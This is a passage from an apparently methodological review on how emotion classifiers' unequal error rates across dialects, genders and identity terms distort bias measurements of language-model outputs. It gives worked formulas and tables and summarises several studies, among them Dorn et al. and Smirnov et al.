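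Attenuation cannot reverse a difference as long as *t* is larger than *f*, which is true of any useful classifier. A researcher who knew that the error rates were equal across groups could therefore treat a reported gap as a lower limit on the true gap, apart from random variation.

Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*, measured the shrinkage on real text, though for human values such as security and achievement instead of emotions. They compared a classifier's counts with expert labels for 14,569 sentences from news articles and party manifestos, translated into English from nine languages. With thresholds that brought the classifier's total count within 1% of the experts' total, a ten-point difference between two languages shrank to about six points on average. None of the other thresholds they tried preserved the differences. A separate team had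 labelled each language, so some of the differences in the expert labels may have come from the teams' labelling habits, which a classifier could hardly reproduce from the text.

Averaging scores instead of counting labels does not avoid the problem. Yeste and Rosso also averaged the classifier's probabilities after calibrating them so that about 30% of the sentences with a probability of 0.3 express the value. The overall total was then exact, but a ten-point difference between languages shrank to less than four points.

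### Unequal errors create differences

If the error rates differ between the groups, the errors no longer drop out. For two groups with the same prevalence π, the reported difference is:

r₁ − r₂ = (f₁ − f₂)(1 − π) + (t₁ − t₂)π

The true difference is zero, so the entire reported difference is error. Most texts do not express a given emotion, so 1 − π is large and false positives have the most influence. At a prevalence of 20%, a ten-point gap in the false positive rate adds eight points to the reported difference, while a ten-point gap in recall adds two.

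Take SpanEmo's false positive rates for anger, 25% on GAE tweets and 60% on AAVE tweets, and assume that its recall is 80% and the prevalence of anger 20% in both groups. The assumed recall is plausible: averaged over all emotions, *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* puts SpanEmo's at 82% on the whole sample and 79% on the tweets with the most AAVE features. For 1,000 texts in each group, the counts would be:

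| | GAE | AAVE |
|---|---|---|
| Angry texts | 200 | 200 |
| Angry texts labelled angry | 160 | 160 |
| Other texts labelled angry | 200 | 480 |
| All texts labelled angry | 360 (36%) | 640 (64%) |

The classifier reports a gap of 28 points where none exists.

An error gap this wide may be unusual for chatbot output, much of which is in GAE, but a much narrower gap could explain the entire difference in the bank example. If 10% of the stories in each set are angry and recall is 70% for both, false positive rates of 12.2% for stories about Black women and 5.6% for stories about white women would produce the reported 18% and 12%.

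### Unequal errors also hide and reverse differences

When the true prevalences differ as well, the reported difference has a real part and a false part:

r₁ − r₂ = (t₁ − f₁)(π₁ − π₂) + [(f₁ − f₂)(1 − π₂) + (t₁ − t₂)π₂]

The first term is the true difference after shrinkage, and the bracket is what the error gaps contribute. The two can add together, partly offset each other or cancel. In the next table, the error rates stay the same and only the number of angry texts changes. Differences are AAVE minus GAE, in percentage points.

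| True share, GAE | True share, AAVE | Reported share, GAE | Reported share, AAVE | True difference | Reported difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 36% | 64% | 0 | +28 |
| 40% | 20% | 47% | 64% | −20 | +17 |
| 70% | 17.5% | 63.5% | 63.5% | −52.5 | 0 |

In the second row, the GAE texts are angry twice as often, but the classifier reports more anger in the AAVE texts. In the third, the classifier hides a difference of more than 50 points, and a researcher would report that the model treats the groups alike. With these error rates, the reported share for AAVE always lies between 60% and 80%, whatever the texts express. Even if none of the AAVE texts were angry, the classifier would report more anger in the GAE texts only if more than 63.6% of the GAE texts were angry.

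Yeste and Rosso found a real case in which a classifier's errors offset each other. Differences between manifestos and news kept 96% of their size on average, because the classifier made more false positives in manifestos for the values that manifestos express more often. For concern about equality and justice, it wrongly labelled 8.1% of the manifesto sentences without that value, compared with 2.8% of such news sentences. These extra labels happened to make up for the shrinkage caused by the classifier's other errors, and Yeste and Rosso warn that nothing guarantees the same result in another collection of texts.

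Error gaps also differ between labelling tools. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026), which examines disagreements among language models used to label data, describes choosing a model as implicitly choosing an error profile. The resulting bias can differ in size and direction. This may partly explain why the two toxicity tools that Akyürek and colleagues compared gave results in opposite directions on the same texts.

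### Why more outputs do not help

A researcher might hope that errors average out over thousands of texts. Chance variation does, but an error gap does not. The standard error of a difference between two shares, with *n* texts in each group, is:

√( r₁(1 − r₁)/n + r₂(1 − r₂)/n )

With reported shares of 64% and 36% and 2,000 texts per group, the standard error of the difference is about 1.5 percentage points. The false gap of 28 points is more than 18 times as large, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 25 to 31 points. With 20,000 texts per group, the interval narrows to between 27.1 and 28.9 points, so collecting more texts makes the researcher more confident in the wrong answer.

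As samples grow, a small gap in error rates between groups is more likely to produce a false difference that is statistically significant. Suppose a classifier detects an emotion in 12% of the texts for one group and 10% for another, though the true shares are equal. With 500 texts per group, the standard error of the difference is 2.0 points, and the difference is not significant. With 10,000 per group, the standard error is 0.44 points, and the same false difference easily passes the usual significance test. Bias studies are especially prone to this problem because generating 10,000 more texts with a language model costs little.

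The narrow intervals also cause errors in practice. Yeste and Rosso found 13 of 19 differences statistically significant when they compared manifestos with news using calibrated averages, but five of those 13 were not significant in the expert labels. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) estimated the share of texts in various categories from a language model's labels alone. Even where more than 70% of the labels were correct, the estimates were badly biased and their confidence intervals missed the true share too often.

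### Comparing two language models with the same classifier

Researchers often want to know whether a new language model is less biased than an old one, and score both with the same classifier. It is tempting to assume that the classifier's errors then cancel, much as He and colleagues argued for their comparison of human and generated tweets. The reported gap for either model is:

(f₁ − f₂) + (t₁ − f₁)π₁ − (t₂ − f₂)π₂

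If the classifier's error rates for each group are the same on both models' texts, then f₁ − f₂ is the same for both models and disappears when the researcher subtracts one model's gap from the other's. The remaining terms depend on how angry each model's texts are. They also cancel if, for each group, the two models' texts are equally angry, but a new model's texts may well be less angry than the old one's.

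Suppose an old model writes angry texts 20% of the time for both groups, and a new one does so 5% of the time. With the SpanEmo error rates, the reported gap between the groups is 28 points for the old model and 33 points for the new one (about 28% versus 61%). Neither model treats the groups differently, but the new one looks more biased because the classifier has more calm texts to mislabel.

A change of style can have the opposite effect. Suppose the old model answers AAVE prompts in AAVE, while the new one answers all prompts in GAE. The false positive rate is then 25% for all the new model's texts, so its reported gap falls from 28 points to zero even if the emotions have not changed. The study would report a reduction in affective bias when the new model had only stopped using the dialect.

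*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly cancellation can fail, though it tested correctness instead of emotion. Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 answered exam questions, and Mistral Large judged the answers. In mathematics, Gemma was actually 0.3 points ahead but 4.6 points behind according to the judge's labels. In biology, it was 4.8 points ahead but 12.7 points behind according to the labels. Both confidence intervals excluded zero, and a second judge produced similar errors.

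The biology result arose because the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The judge's *t* − *f* was .09 for Gemma's answers, compared with .38 for Qwen's. An emotion classifier could have the same problem if one model writes plainly and the other often uses irony, though Fiedler's experiment does not show how common that would be.

### When the group labels are also uncertain

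The discussion so far has assumed that each text's group is known. This is true when the researcher specifies the group in the prompt, but studies that compare models with human writers often have to guess the writer's group, as He and colleagues did with the politics of Twitter users. Other studies infer gender or race from names.

Wrong guesses mix the groups. Suppose a share *a* of the texts assigned to group 1 really belong to group 2, and a share *b* of those assigned to group 2 really belong to group 1. If the misplaced texts are typical of their true group, the contrast becomes:

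(1 − a − b)(π₁ − π₂)

If 20% of each group is assigned to the wrong group, a ten-point difference shrinks to six points. A classifier with a recall of 70% and a false positive rate of 10% shrinks it further, to 3.6 points. Both errors reduce the difference here, so a study could easily miss a substantial one.

Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, measured this kind of shrinkage in voter records, which have no emotion labels but include self-reported race. They had several tools infer the race of 19,998 North Carolina voters from their names, and some tools also used addresses. By self-reported race, 73.3% of Black voters and 20.4% of White voters were registered Democrats, a gap of 52.9 points. When they treated each tool's most likely category as the voter's race, every tool understated the gap, by between 36% and 65%. The tool with the smallest error, the language model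 Claude Haiku, understated the gap by more than a third even though it was right about 89.3% of the voters it labelled.

Haiku also provides an exception to the shrinkage. It returned "Unknown" for about half of the voters, and disproportionately for older Black voters, so those it did label as Black were younger than Black voters in general. The true age gap between White and Black voters was 4.3 years, and Haiku's labels overstated it by six years. Pipal and colleagues attribute 4.4 of those years to the missing labels. Discarding texts whose author's group is unclear can cause the same problem if those texts differ in emotion from the rest.

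### How often research ignores these errors

*Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan, 2023) explains that random errors make the result more conservative in a linear regression with two variables. With more variables, or in a logistic regression, even random errors can exaggerate an effect. Errors that depend on another variable in the study can bias the result in any direction. Many researchers nevertheless believe that misclassification only makes results more conservative.

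They demonstrated this with 448,000 comments from news sites, using toxicity ratings from human annotators and Perspective API's labels for the same comments. The tool was 92% accurate, but it disproportionately mislabelled comments as toxic when the writers disclosed their race or ethnicity. A regression using its labels showed a small negative relationship between toxicity and the number of likes that was undetectable with the human labels.

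TeBlunthuis and colleagues then simulated datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 texts in which they knew the true answer and the classifier was right 72% to 74% of the time. When the classifier measured a predictor, the uncorrected estimate shrank towards zero if the errors were random and had the wrong sign if they depended on the outcome.

A bias study is more like their other two simulations, in which the classifier measures the outcome, because the emotion classifier measures the outcome and the group is the predictor. Random errors biased the uncorrected estimate in those simulations too, and errors related to a predictor biased it dramatically, even though the correlation was only 0.1. The simulated effects were large and the classifiers mediocre, so the exact amounts of bias in the estimates do not carry over to other studies, but larger samples did not bring the estimates closer to the true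 values.

TeBlunthuis and colleagues found that few researchers had dealt with this problem. They reviewed 48 studies from 2013 to 2021 that used trained text classifiers, more than half of them in communication journals. About 85% reported measures such as precision or recall, but only 19% stated that the classifier's errors might affect the measurement. Only one study corrected for these errors, although statistical methods for doing so already existed.

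Newer labelling tools have not removed the risk. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 language models, and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. With the best models tested, about 31% of the conclusions differed from those based on human labels. In most of these cases the models' labels missed a real effect, as one would expect if attenuation is common. The risk of a wrong conclusion ranged from 5% for detecting humour to more than 65% for classifying ideology, so the average is a poor guide to any one emotion task.

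Baumann and colleagues found that 100 human labels were better for avoiding false discoveries than 100,000 labels from a language model. They also reviewed 93 papers that tested language models as annotators or advised on their use, and only four mentioned that labelling errors could lead to false conclusions in later analysis.

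## Errors that depend on who wrote the text: dialect and gender

Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) tested emotion classifiers on tweets in two dialects in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, the source of the 25% and 60% false positive rates in the earlier examples. Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test on posts by men and women in *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men*. Both teams studied human writers. A language model has no gender and can switch dialect on request, so the classifiers' error rates in these studies apply to its outputs only in some situations.

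### Anger in AAVE tweets

Dorn and colleagues started with 2.7 million tweets posted in Los Angeles County between 2010 and 2014. They did not know the writers' race, so they scored the text for "dialect density". A program looked for features of AAVE, such as "ain't", "be" for habitual actions ("I be out every Friday") and a missing "is" ("She a nurse"), and averaged the results. The score is a reasonable stand-in for race, since it had a correlation of .68 with the share of African American residents in the neighbourhood a tweet came from. It is imperfect because many Black people do not tweet in AAVE, and many other people use some of its features.

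They then drew a sample of 875 tweets, about half of them dense in AAVE. Twelve annotators, three of them African Americans fluent in AAVE, rated each of seven emotions as absent, slight or strong. The reference labels for the AAVE-dense half used only those three annotators' ratings, although the others rated these tweets too. The labels for the other half, which the paper treats as GAE, used the ratings of all twelve. Dorn and colleagues chose this design because outsiders often misread the dialect. For example, White readers may take "You're a fool" as an insult when it is banter between friends.

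Of the seven systems tested, four did well enough to compare: SpanEmo, GPT-4o-mini, Latimer, and a model trained on GoEmotions. Latimer is a GPT model with extra training on texts such as oral histories and folk tales. All four labelled calm AAVE tweets as angry more than twice as often as calm GAE tweets.

| System | False positive rate for anger, all tweets | Rate on AAVE divided by rate on GAE |
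|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 12% | 2.8 |
| Latimer | 11% | 2.6 |
| GoEmotions model | 15% | 2.3 |
| SpanEmo | 37% | 2.3 |

The ratios are a poor measure of the harm. SpanEmo shares the lowest ratio but has the widest error gap, at 35 percentage points. The overall rates suggest gaps of just over ten points for the other three.

GPT-4o-mini missed joy four times as often in AAVE tweets as in GAE tweets, though it missed only 9% of joyful tweets overall. It also wrongly labeled GAE tweets as joyful 1.6 times as often as AAVE tweets. Both errors lower the measured joy in AAVE relative to GAE. A researcher who used GPT-4o-mini to compare two equally cheerful sets of tweets would therefore find the AAVE set both angrier and less joyful.

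SpanEmo's average precision over all emotions was 33% on the whole sample and 35% on the AAVE-dense tweets, so this average does not reflect the model's error gap for anger.

### Why the classifiers see anger

Two of the AAVE features in the dialect score involve profanity. One is the n-word, which Black speakers often use in a neutral or friendly way. The other is "ass" as a kind of pronoun or intensifier, as in "I divorced his ass". To find out which features influenced the labels, Dorn and colleagues fitted a regression for each emotion and each annotator, and did the same for the four systems.

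For the AAVE-fluent annotators, the most influential feature was "done" for a completed action ("she done left already"), with an average coefficient of .29. The two profanity features, the n-word and "ass", followed at .17 each. For the other annotators, the n-word came first at .29 and "ass" second at .21. Both words also influenced the systems more than the AAVE-fluent annotators, with coefficients of .24 for "ass" and .20 for the n-word. The systems' outputs for anger, disgust and joy also agreed more with the other annotators' judgments than with those of the AAVE-fluent annotators.

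The obvious explanation is that the systems learned from labels by people unfamiliar with AAVE. The GoEmotions raters from India, for example, were unlikely to recognise a friendly insult between Black Americans. Dorn and colleagues did not test this explanation, which would require retraining a classifier on labels from AAVE speakers. Profanity also explains only part of the pattern. Together, all the dialect features in the regression explained 27% of the variation in SpanEmo's anger labels and 20% of the variation in those of the AAVE-fluent annotators.

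Latimer's extra training may have helped slightly. It missed joy 3.5 times as often in AAVE, compared with four times for GPT-4o-mini, and its ratio for false anger was 2.6, compared with 2.8. Differences this small could easily be due to chance in a sample of 875 tweets.

### How far to trust the 25% and 60%

SpanEmo's gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Even with only 200 calm AAVE tweets and 400 calm GAE tweets, the 95% confidence interval around 35 points would extend about eight points each way. The reference labels are a bigger concern, because the labels for anger in AAVE depend on the judgement of three people, with two ratings for 76% of the AAVE-dense tweets and one for the rest. These three agreed with each other about anger more than the outsiders did, with a kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect) of .71 compared with .50. Their kappa for joy was only .50, which makes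 the fourfold figure for missed joy less certain.

The two halves of the sample also had different labelling rules. GAE tweets had 3.4 ratings on average, and the most common rating decided the label. When two annotators split between "absent" and "strong", Dorn and colleagues counted the emotion as present, and such ties are more likely to decide the label when a tweet has only two ratings. The AAVE speakers also marked more emotion than the outsiders did in both halves, except for disgust in AAVE tweets. These differences should have made anger labels more likely in the AAVE half, leaving fewer tweets that a classifier could wrongly label as angry. They are therefore unlikely to have created the gap in false positives, and may have narrowed it.

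They may, however, have affected the prevalence of anger. SpanEmo's overall false positive rate of 37% is much closer to its GAE rate (25%) than to its AAVE rate (60%), so about two thirds of the tweets without anger must have been in the GAE half. Together with SpanEmo's precision and recall for anger, this implies that roughly 45% of the AAVE-dense tweets had a reference label of anger, compared with about 12% of the others. The two halves differed in content as well as dialect. A calm tweet from a collection full of swearing and arguments may be harder to classify than a calm tweet about lunch, whatever its dialect. That difficulty could account for some of the 35-point difference, but measuring how much would require pairs of tweets with the same meaning in both dialects.

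The very low threshold also limits these results. Dorn and colleagues counted an emotion as present if SpanEmo or the GoEmotions model gave it a score of at least 0.05. SpanEmo detected 91% of the angry tweets, but only 49% of its anger labels were correct. With a threshold of 0.5, SpanEmo should produce fewer false positives in both dialects, so the 25% and 60% figures would not apply. The low threshold does not explain the disparity, however, because GPT-4o-mini and Latimer chose labels without any threshold and had higher ratios.

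Dorn and colleagues also compared predicted anger with census data for Los Angeles neighbourhoods. The median correlation across systems was .27 with the share of African American residents and −.51 with the share of White residents. These medians exclude GPT-4o-mini and Latimer, which had labelled only 2,500 tweets because of cost, but include small versions of Llama and DeepSeek that had done badly on the labelled sample.

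They read the correlation as a sign that classifiers reinforce a stereotype. The error rates make this plausible, but the 2.7 million tweets have no reference labels, so the correlation could also partly reflect differences in expressed anger, which the labelled sample suggests existed. A health researcher who mapped anger with SpanEmo would find more of it in Black neighbourhoods but could not tell how much of the difference came from the classifier's errors.

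### More errors on posts by men

Smirnov and colleagues used writers' own mood tags instead of labels from annotators. The posts came from TalkLife, a social network where people write about their feelings and tag each post with a mood, such as Lonely or Excited. The dataset has 1,711,514 posts, each with one of 16 mood tags, from 146,883 users who had given their gender as male or female.

Smirnov and colleagues tested 18 models: six trained classifiers, three word lists and nine large language models. They compared errors for men and women on each of the 16 tags, on five broader emotions, and on positive and negative posts overall, for 23 labels per model and 414 model-label combinations. Because the tools have different label lists, they converted every output to positive, negative or neutral. A "valence error" is an output with the opposite sentiment, such as positive for a post tagged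 Lonely. A "salience error" is a neutral output for a post with a positive or negative tag. Labeling an angry post as sad counts as neither error, so the results show how often tools mistake whether a feeling is positive or negative, but provide little evidence of how often they confuse one negative emotion with another.

Smirnov and colleagues preregistered the design and significance thresholds for their tests of classifiers and word lists. They compared each tool's valence errors for men and women on posts grouped by positive or negative valence, by broad emotion, and by single mood tag. Errors were significantly higher for men in all 18 comparisons by valence, 43 of the 45 by broad emotion, and 115 of the 144 by mood tag, and were never significantly higher for women.

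All nine language models, including versions of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3, also made more errors of both kinds on men's posts. This part of the study was exploratory and used a single prompt. To protect users' privacy, the team ran only open models on its own computers, the largest with 30 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the far larger commercial models that many researchers now use as labellers.

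### The bias attribution factor

With 1.7 million posts, even a trivial difference can be significant, so the size of the gap matters more. Smirnov and colleagues express it as a "bias attribution factor", which is the relative difference in detected emotion that would appear between women and men who express the emotion equally often. If a tool's error rate is *e* for women and *e* + Δ for men, the factor is:

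k = (1 − e) / (1 − e − Δ) − 1

Suppose 40% of women's posts and 40% of men's posts are sad, and a classifier misses 30% of the women's sad posts and 37% of the men's. It detects sadness in 28% of the women's posts and 25.2% of the men's. Since 28 divided by 25.2 is 1.11, a researcher would report that women were 11% more likely to write a sad post.

The factor was above 10% in 48% of the combinations of model and mood tag, with a maximum of about 50%. For comparison, Smirnov and colleagues cite a 40% increase in sadness on US social media after the basketball player Kobe Bryant died. Averaged over all models, the factor was highest for Excited (24%), Furious (17%) and Lonely (16%). It was 5% for Angry and 4% for Annoyed and Frustrated, so this error would affect a study of ordinary anger less than a study of loneliness.

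These figures apply when one sample is all women and the other is all men. Most samples are mixed, which makes the effect much smaller. In the example, if one sample is 60% women and the other is 40%, the classifier detects about 67% of the sad posts in one and 66% in the other, a relative difference of 2%. Smirnov and colleagues warn that a change in which gender is more active online could look like a change in emotion. This is true in principle, but only a large shift in activity could look like the reaction to a celebrity's death.

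The factor also leaves out false positives. It compares only the two groups' *t*π and ignores the *f*(1 − π) term of the general error formula. Yet the same study found more valence errors on men's positive posts, meaning that more of them were labelled negative. Suppose that in the example, with "negative" in place of "sad", the classifier also labels 10% of women's positive posts and 14% of men's as negative. It then labels 34% of all women's posts negative (28% + 6%) and 33.6% of all men's (25.2% + 8.4%). The factor is still 11%, but the reported difference is only 0.4 percentage points. Predicting the bias in a particular comparison therefore requires both error rates.

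### Do men put less of what they feel into words?

A mood tag records what the writer felt, which may not be what the text expresses. If a man tags "Work again tomorrow" as Lonely, a reader cannot tell from the text that he felt lonely. If men write such posts more often than women, every classifier will be less accurate on men's posts, even if it correctly identifies the emotion each text expresses. Smirnov and colleagues cite psychological research in which women express emotion more and men report more difficulty describing their feelings.

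Some of their results fit this explanation. The gap was larger for salience errors than for valence errors, as one would expect if men's posts often contain little emotion. The word lists also did worse on men's posts, and they cannot have learned to misread men's sentences because they only look up words. They probably found fewer emotion words in men's posts, or more misleading ones. *Tracking Sentiment in Mail* (2013) provides some evidence that men and women use emotion words to different degrees in work emails. The valence errors are not clear evidence against the explanation, because some of the tools have no neutral label and must guess when a text shows little emotion.

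Smirnov and colleagues suspected that human annotators misread emotions in men's texts and that classifiers learn these errors from the annotators' labels. They checked this with the dataset from *Crowdsourcing and Validating Event-focused Emotion Corpora for German and English* (Troiano, Padó and Klinger, 2019). People in the UK and Ireland had completed sentences such as "I felt joy when…", and five annotators had guessed the emotion in each text with the emotion word hidden. The annotators got 27.8% of labels wrong on men's texts and 23.6% on women's. Using the majority label for each text, the error rates were 23.4% and 18.2%.

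The mix of emotions cannot explain this gap, since men wrote between 40% and 46% of the texts for every emotion. The first comparison has a p-value of .001, but it treats five guesses about the same sentence as independent, so it overstates the evidence. The comparison using majority labels avoids that problem, but its p-value is .047, just below the usual .05 threshold. More importantly, the result fits both explanations, because annotators would do worse on men's texts if they misread men or if those texts contained less information about the emotion.

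The German half of the same dataset allows a rough test, which Smirnov and colleagues did not use, of whether emotions are generally hard to recognize in short texts by men. Men wrote 78% of the German texts, which average 13 words and punctuation marks, compared with 25 for the English ones. Troiano and colleagues suggest that the differences in length and gender may be related. German annotators guessed wrong for about 24% of the labels, slightly less often than the English annotators (25%). This hints that men's brevity does not in itself make their emotions hard to recognize, but the evidence is weak because the writers, annotators and language all differ.

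Some evidence also suggests that readers miss emotion that is in the text. In Li and colleagues' study, annotators who matched the writer's demographics recovered 39% of the writer's own labels, compared with 35% for other annotators. Both groups read the same words, so the matched annotators must have read them better. But the study had too few posts to examine gender alone. Adding the writer's age, gender and race to the prompt left language models' median F1 unchanged at .40.

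Better training labels might not close the gap either, because part of what a writer felt is not in the text. *Uncovering the Limits of Text-based Emotion Detection* (2021) describes a model trained on posts that the writers had labelled themselves. The model's labels still matched those of outside readers better than those of the writers, with a micro-F1 about 36% higher. Using more readers also helps little. When Bagdon and colleagues replaced one reader's guess with the majority vote of three, the average F1 against the writer's own label rose only from .47 to .48.

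Both explanations are probably partly true, but the TalkLife data cannot show how much each contributes. To find out, researchers would need to have men and women label the same posts and count how often a classifier misses emotions that those readers see. Until someone does this, the gap in errors between men's and women's posts is best treated as a difference in how well classifiers detect what writers feel. Misreading of the text may account for part of it.

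### When the writer is a language model

Many outputs avoid these problems because chatbots usually answer in standard English. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (Dunlap and McCoy, 2026) cites earlier research in which ChatGPT did so even when native speakers of other dialects wrote to it. If a model writes standard English for every group, a classifier's weakness on AAVE cannot create a difference between the groups' scores.

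The errors matter most when researchers compare outputs with human text. In the Los Angeles data, just under 15% of the tweets were dense in AAVE. Suppose a model imitates the whole dataset in GAE, and 20% of both the human and the generated tweets are angry. With SpanEmo's error rates and equal recall for both dialects, the human tweets would appear about four percentage points angrier than the generated ones. A researcher might wrongly report that the model had reduced the anger, when it had only removed the AAVE. A similar error could affect comparisons like the one by He and colleagues if one political camp's tweets contained more AAVE than the other's.

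The writer's gender can cause a similar error. If a human baseline comes mainly from men, a classifier may undercount what those writers felt, and the model's text will seem more emotional by comparison. But if a model writes flatter text as a male persona than as a female one, the lower emotion score correctly describes the output, because there is no hidden feeling for the classifier to miss. That gap may be the affective bias the researcher is looking for.

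A prompt can also lead the model to write in a dialect. A model asked for a story about a Black woman at the bank may have her speak AAVE in the dialogue. Suppose it did so in 10% of those stories and never in the stories about white women, and that SpanEmo's error rates for tweets applied to stories. The share of stories about Black women wrongly labeled angry would then rise by about three percentage points, half of the six-point difference in the bank example. The use of AAVE might be a stereotype worth reporting, but it would not be evidence of anger. Persona prompts and instructions written in AAVE can cause the same error whenever the model answers in AAVE.

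It is less clear how large the error would be on AAVE written by a model, because models write the dialect differently from people. Dunlap and McCoy asked GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 for life-story interviews and tweets in AAVE, and compared them with 272 interviews with native speakers and about 110,000 human tweets. The table shows how many sentences per 10,000 in the interviews contain each feature. Negative concord is the use of several negatives for a single negation, as in "I don't never have no problems".

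| Feature | Human | Gemma 2 | Llama 3 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative concord | 515 | 188 | 231 | 23 |
| "Ain't" | 85 | 254 | 159 | 1 |
| Habitual "be" | 30 | 5 | 14 | 11 |

GPT-4o-mini's interviews contained almost no "ain't", while Gemma 2 used it three times as often as the human speakers. In tweets, Llama 3 used it more than three times as often as people did. An error rate measured on human AAVE is therefore a poor guide to a classifier's errors on any of these models' AAVE, and one measured on Gemma's version may not apply to GPT's. Given what Dorn and colleagues found, profanity may matter more than grammar. If commercial chatbots swear less than people on Twitter, which seems likely, a classifier may wrongly label their AAVE as angry less often than it does human tweets. That guess needs to be checked by labelling some of the outputs.

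Dunlap and McCoy also scored the texts with VADER, a word list that rates sentiment, not emotion, from −1 to +1. Sentences averaged .135 in the human texts, .146 for Gemma 2, .160 for Llama 3 and .260 for GPT-4o-mini. They conclude that the models, especially GPT-4o-mini, presented AAVE speakers in an unusually positive tone.

They report no check of VADER on AAVE, and VADER's errors could contribute to the result. "I don't never have no problems" is cheerful, but a word list could easily score it as negative because it contains three negatives and the word "problems". The human speakers used such sentences in interviews far more often than GPT-4o-mini did, so this mistake would lower the human average most. The texts also differ in form, since real interviews stop and start while the models wrote continuous narratives.

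Still, the content supports the conclusion for GPT-4o-mini. In the GPT-4o-mini stories that Dunlap and McCoy read, narrators escape through basketball or the army, feel called to give back, and mentor young Black girls. Many of the models' stories combine this uplifting tone with stereotypes about absent fathers, gangs and poverty. Such stories can still get a high sentiment score or a low anger score, so a researcher who relied on either score would have missed the stereotypes, which are the most troubling feature of the texts.

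### Age, non-native English and other languages

There is much less evidence about other kinds of writers. Li and colleagues recruited writers from three age groups but had too few posts to test the effect of age separately. Smirnov and colleagues did not break down errors by age, although young and old users may well differ in their slang and use of emojis.

Dataset design can easily exclude non-native writers. Troiano and colleagues accepted English texts only from the UK and Ireland, and German texts only from Germany and Austria, because many non-native participants would otherwise have submitted machine translations. This was a sensible way to protect the data, but the dataset cannot be used to measure how well annotators or classifiers label learners' English. For national varieties, *Experiences from Creating a Benchmark for Sentiment Classification for Varieties of English* (2024)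 describes a test set of reviews posted in Australia, India and the UK. The test set covers sentiment instead of emotion and identifies the variety by where a review was posted, so a review posted in India by a British tourist would count as Indian English.

In other languages, the available studies mostly compare writers with readers, not groups of writers with each other. *Expressions Causing Differences in Emotion Recognition in Social Networking Service Documents* (2022) discusses a Japanese dataset in which the writer and three readers rated each post. Readers tended to underestimate the writers' emotions, especially anger and trust. A Japanese classifier trained on the readers' ratings would probably also underestimate writers' anger, but this would distort a comparison between groups only if the classifier missed more anger in one group than in another.

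Comparisons between languages are also difficult because translated labels do not always cover the same feelings. In the data from Troiano and colleagues, a simple classifier trained on English texts had the same average accuracy, 47 out of 100, on the English descriptions and on the German ones after machine translation. But annotators mistook 25% of the English descriptions of disgust for anger, and they made this mistake much less often in German. English speakers also use "disgust" for moral outrage, while the German writers mostly used "Ekel" for physical revulsion. A researcher who asked a model for stories about disgust in both languages could find more anger in the English ones simply because the English word has a broader meaning.

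## Errors that depend on which group the text mentions

A chatbot that answers in standard English avoids the dialect errors, but its answers may still name the group. If a prompt asks for a story about a Black woman, the story may repeat the word "Black", and the classifier scores that word with the rest of the text. This often threatens the measurement more directly than dialect does, because the researcher deliberately used different identity terms in the two sets of prompts.

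### How an identity term becomes evidence of emotion

Suppose raters labelled 10% of training tweets as fearful, but 40% of those containing the word "Muslim", because many of the tweets with that word were about terrorism or attacks on mosques. A classifier trained on these labels will make fewer mistakes on the training tweets if it raises the fear score whenever "Muslim" appears. Raising the score also helps on similar tweets, but it makes the classifier overestimate fear in a story about a Muslim dentist who grows tomatoes.

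Kadan, Deepak P. and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding latent affective bias in large pre-trained neural language models*, looked for such imbalances in 10,030 tweets from the 2018 competition on emotion in tweets. They counted how often terms for a group appeared with words for anger, fear, joy or sadness. Anger made up 52% of the matches for African Americans and 23% of those for European Americans, while joy made up 13% and 34%, respectively. These percentages are consistent with totals of only 46 and 102 matches, so a few dozen tweets may account for the whole imbalance.

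The language model that the classifier is built on has also learned associations from a much larger body of text. In a sample of WebText, the web pages used to train GPT-2, fear made up 36% of the matches for Muslims and 17% of those for Christians. The counts do not distinguish who is afraid of whom, so a sentence about Muslims who fear an attack counts the same as one about people who fear Muslims. The placeholders in GoEmotions do not remove these earlier associations.

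### Swapping one term for another

Researchers usually detect these effects with a swap test, in which they change only the identity term in a sentence and compare the scores of the two versions. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018) ran an early large test of this kind in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*. They wrote eleven templates, such as "The conversation with ___ was heartbreaking" and "I saw ___ in the market", and filled them with pairs such as "my mom" and "my dad" or with first names typical of African Americans and European Americans. The resulting 8,640 sentences are called the Equity Evaluation Corpus.

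Fifty teams in the 2018 competition ran their systems on these sentences without knowing the sentences' purpose, so nobody could tune a system to pass. Each of the 219 systems scored either one emotion or how positive a text was overall, from 0 to 1. The table shows how many systems gave significantly higher scores to sentences with one group's names.

| Score | Higher for African American names | Higher for European American names | No significant difference |
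|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 28 | 7 | 11 |
| Fear | 29 | 12 | 5 |
| Sadness | 35 | 5 | 6 |
| Joy | 7 | 30 | 8 |
| Overall positivity | 4 | 29 | 3 |

More systems gave higher anger scores to sentences about women (21) than to sentences about men (13), and the same was true of joy (25 and 8). More systems gave higher fear scores to sentences about men (23) than to sentences about women (12).

The differences were small, averaging at most 0.03 for the systems with a significant gender difference, although one pair of sentences differed by 0.34. The race comparison averaged scores over twenty names per group, so the effects of individual names could partly cancel, which can't happen in a study that uses one name per group.

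Even a shift of 0.03 can matter when a threshold turns scores into labels. Suppose the word "Black" adds 0.03 to every anger score and the threshold is 0.5. Only stories that would otherwise have scored between 0.47 and 0.50 change label. If 20 of the 500 stories about Black women in the bank example are in that range, the share labelled angry rises by four percentage points, which is two thirds of the reported difference. With the threshold of 0.05 that Dorn and colleagues used for SpanEmo, the shift would instead affect stories that scored between 0.02 and 0.05, and a set of calm stories may include many in that range.

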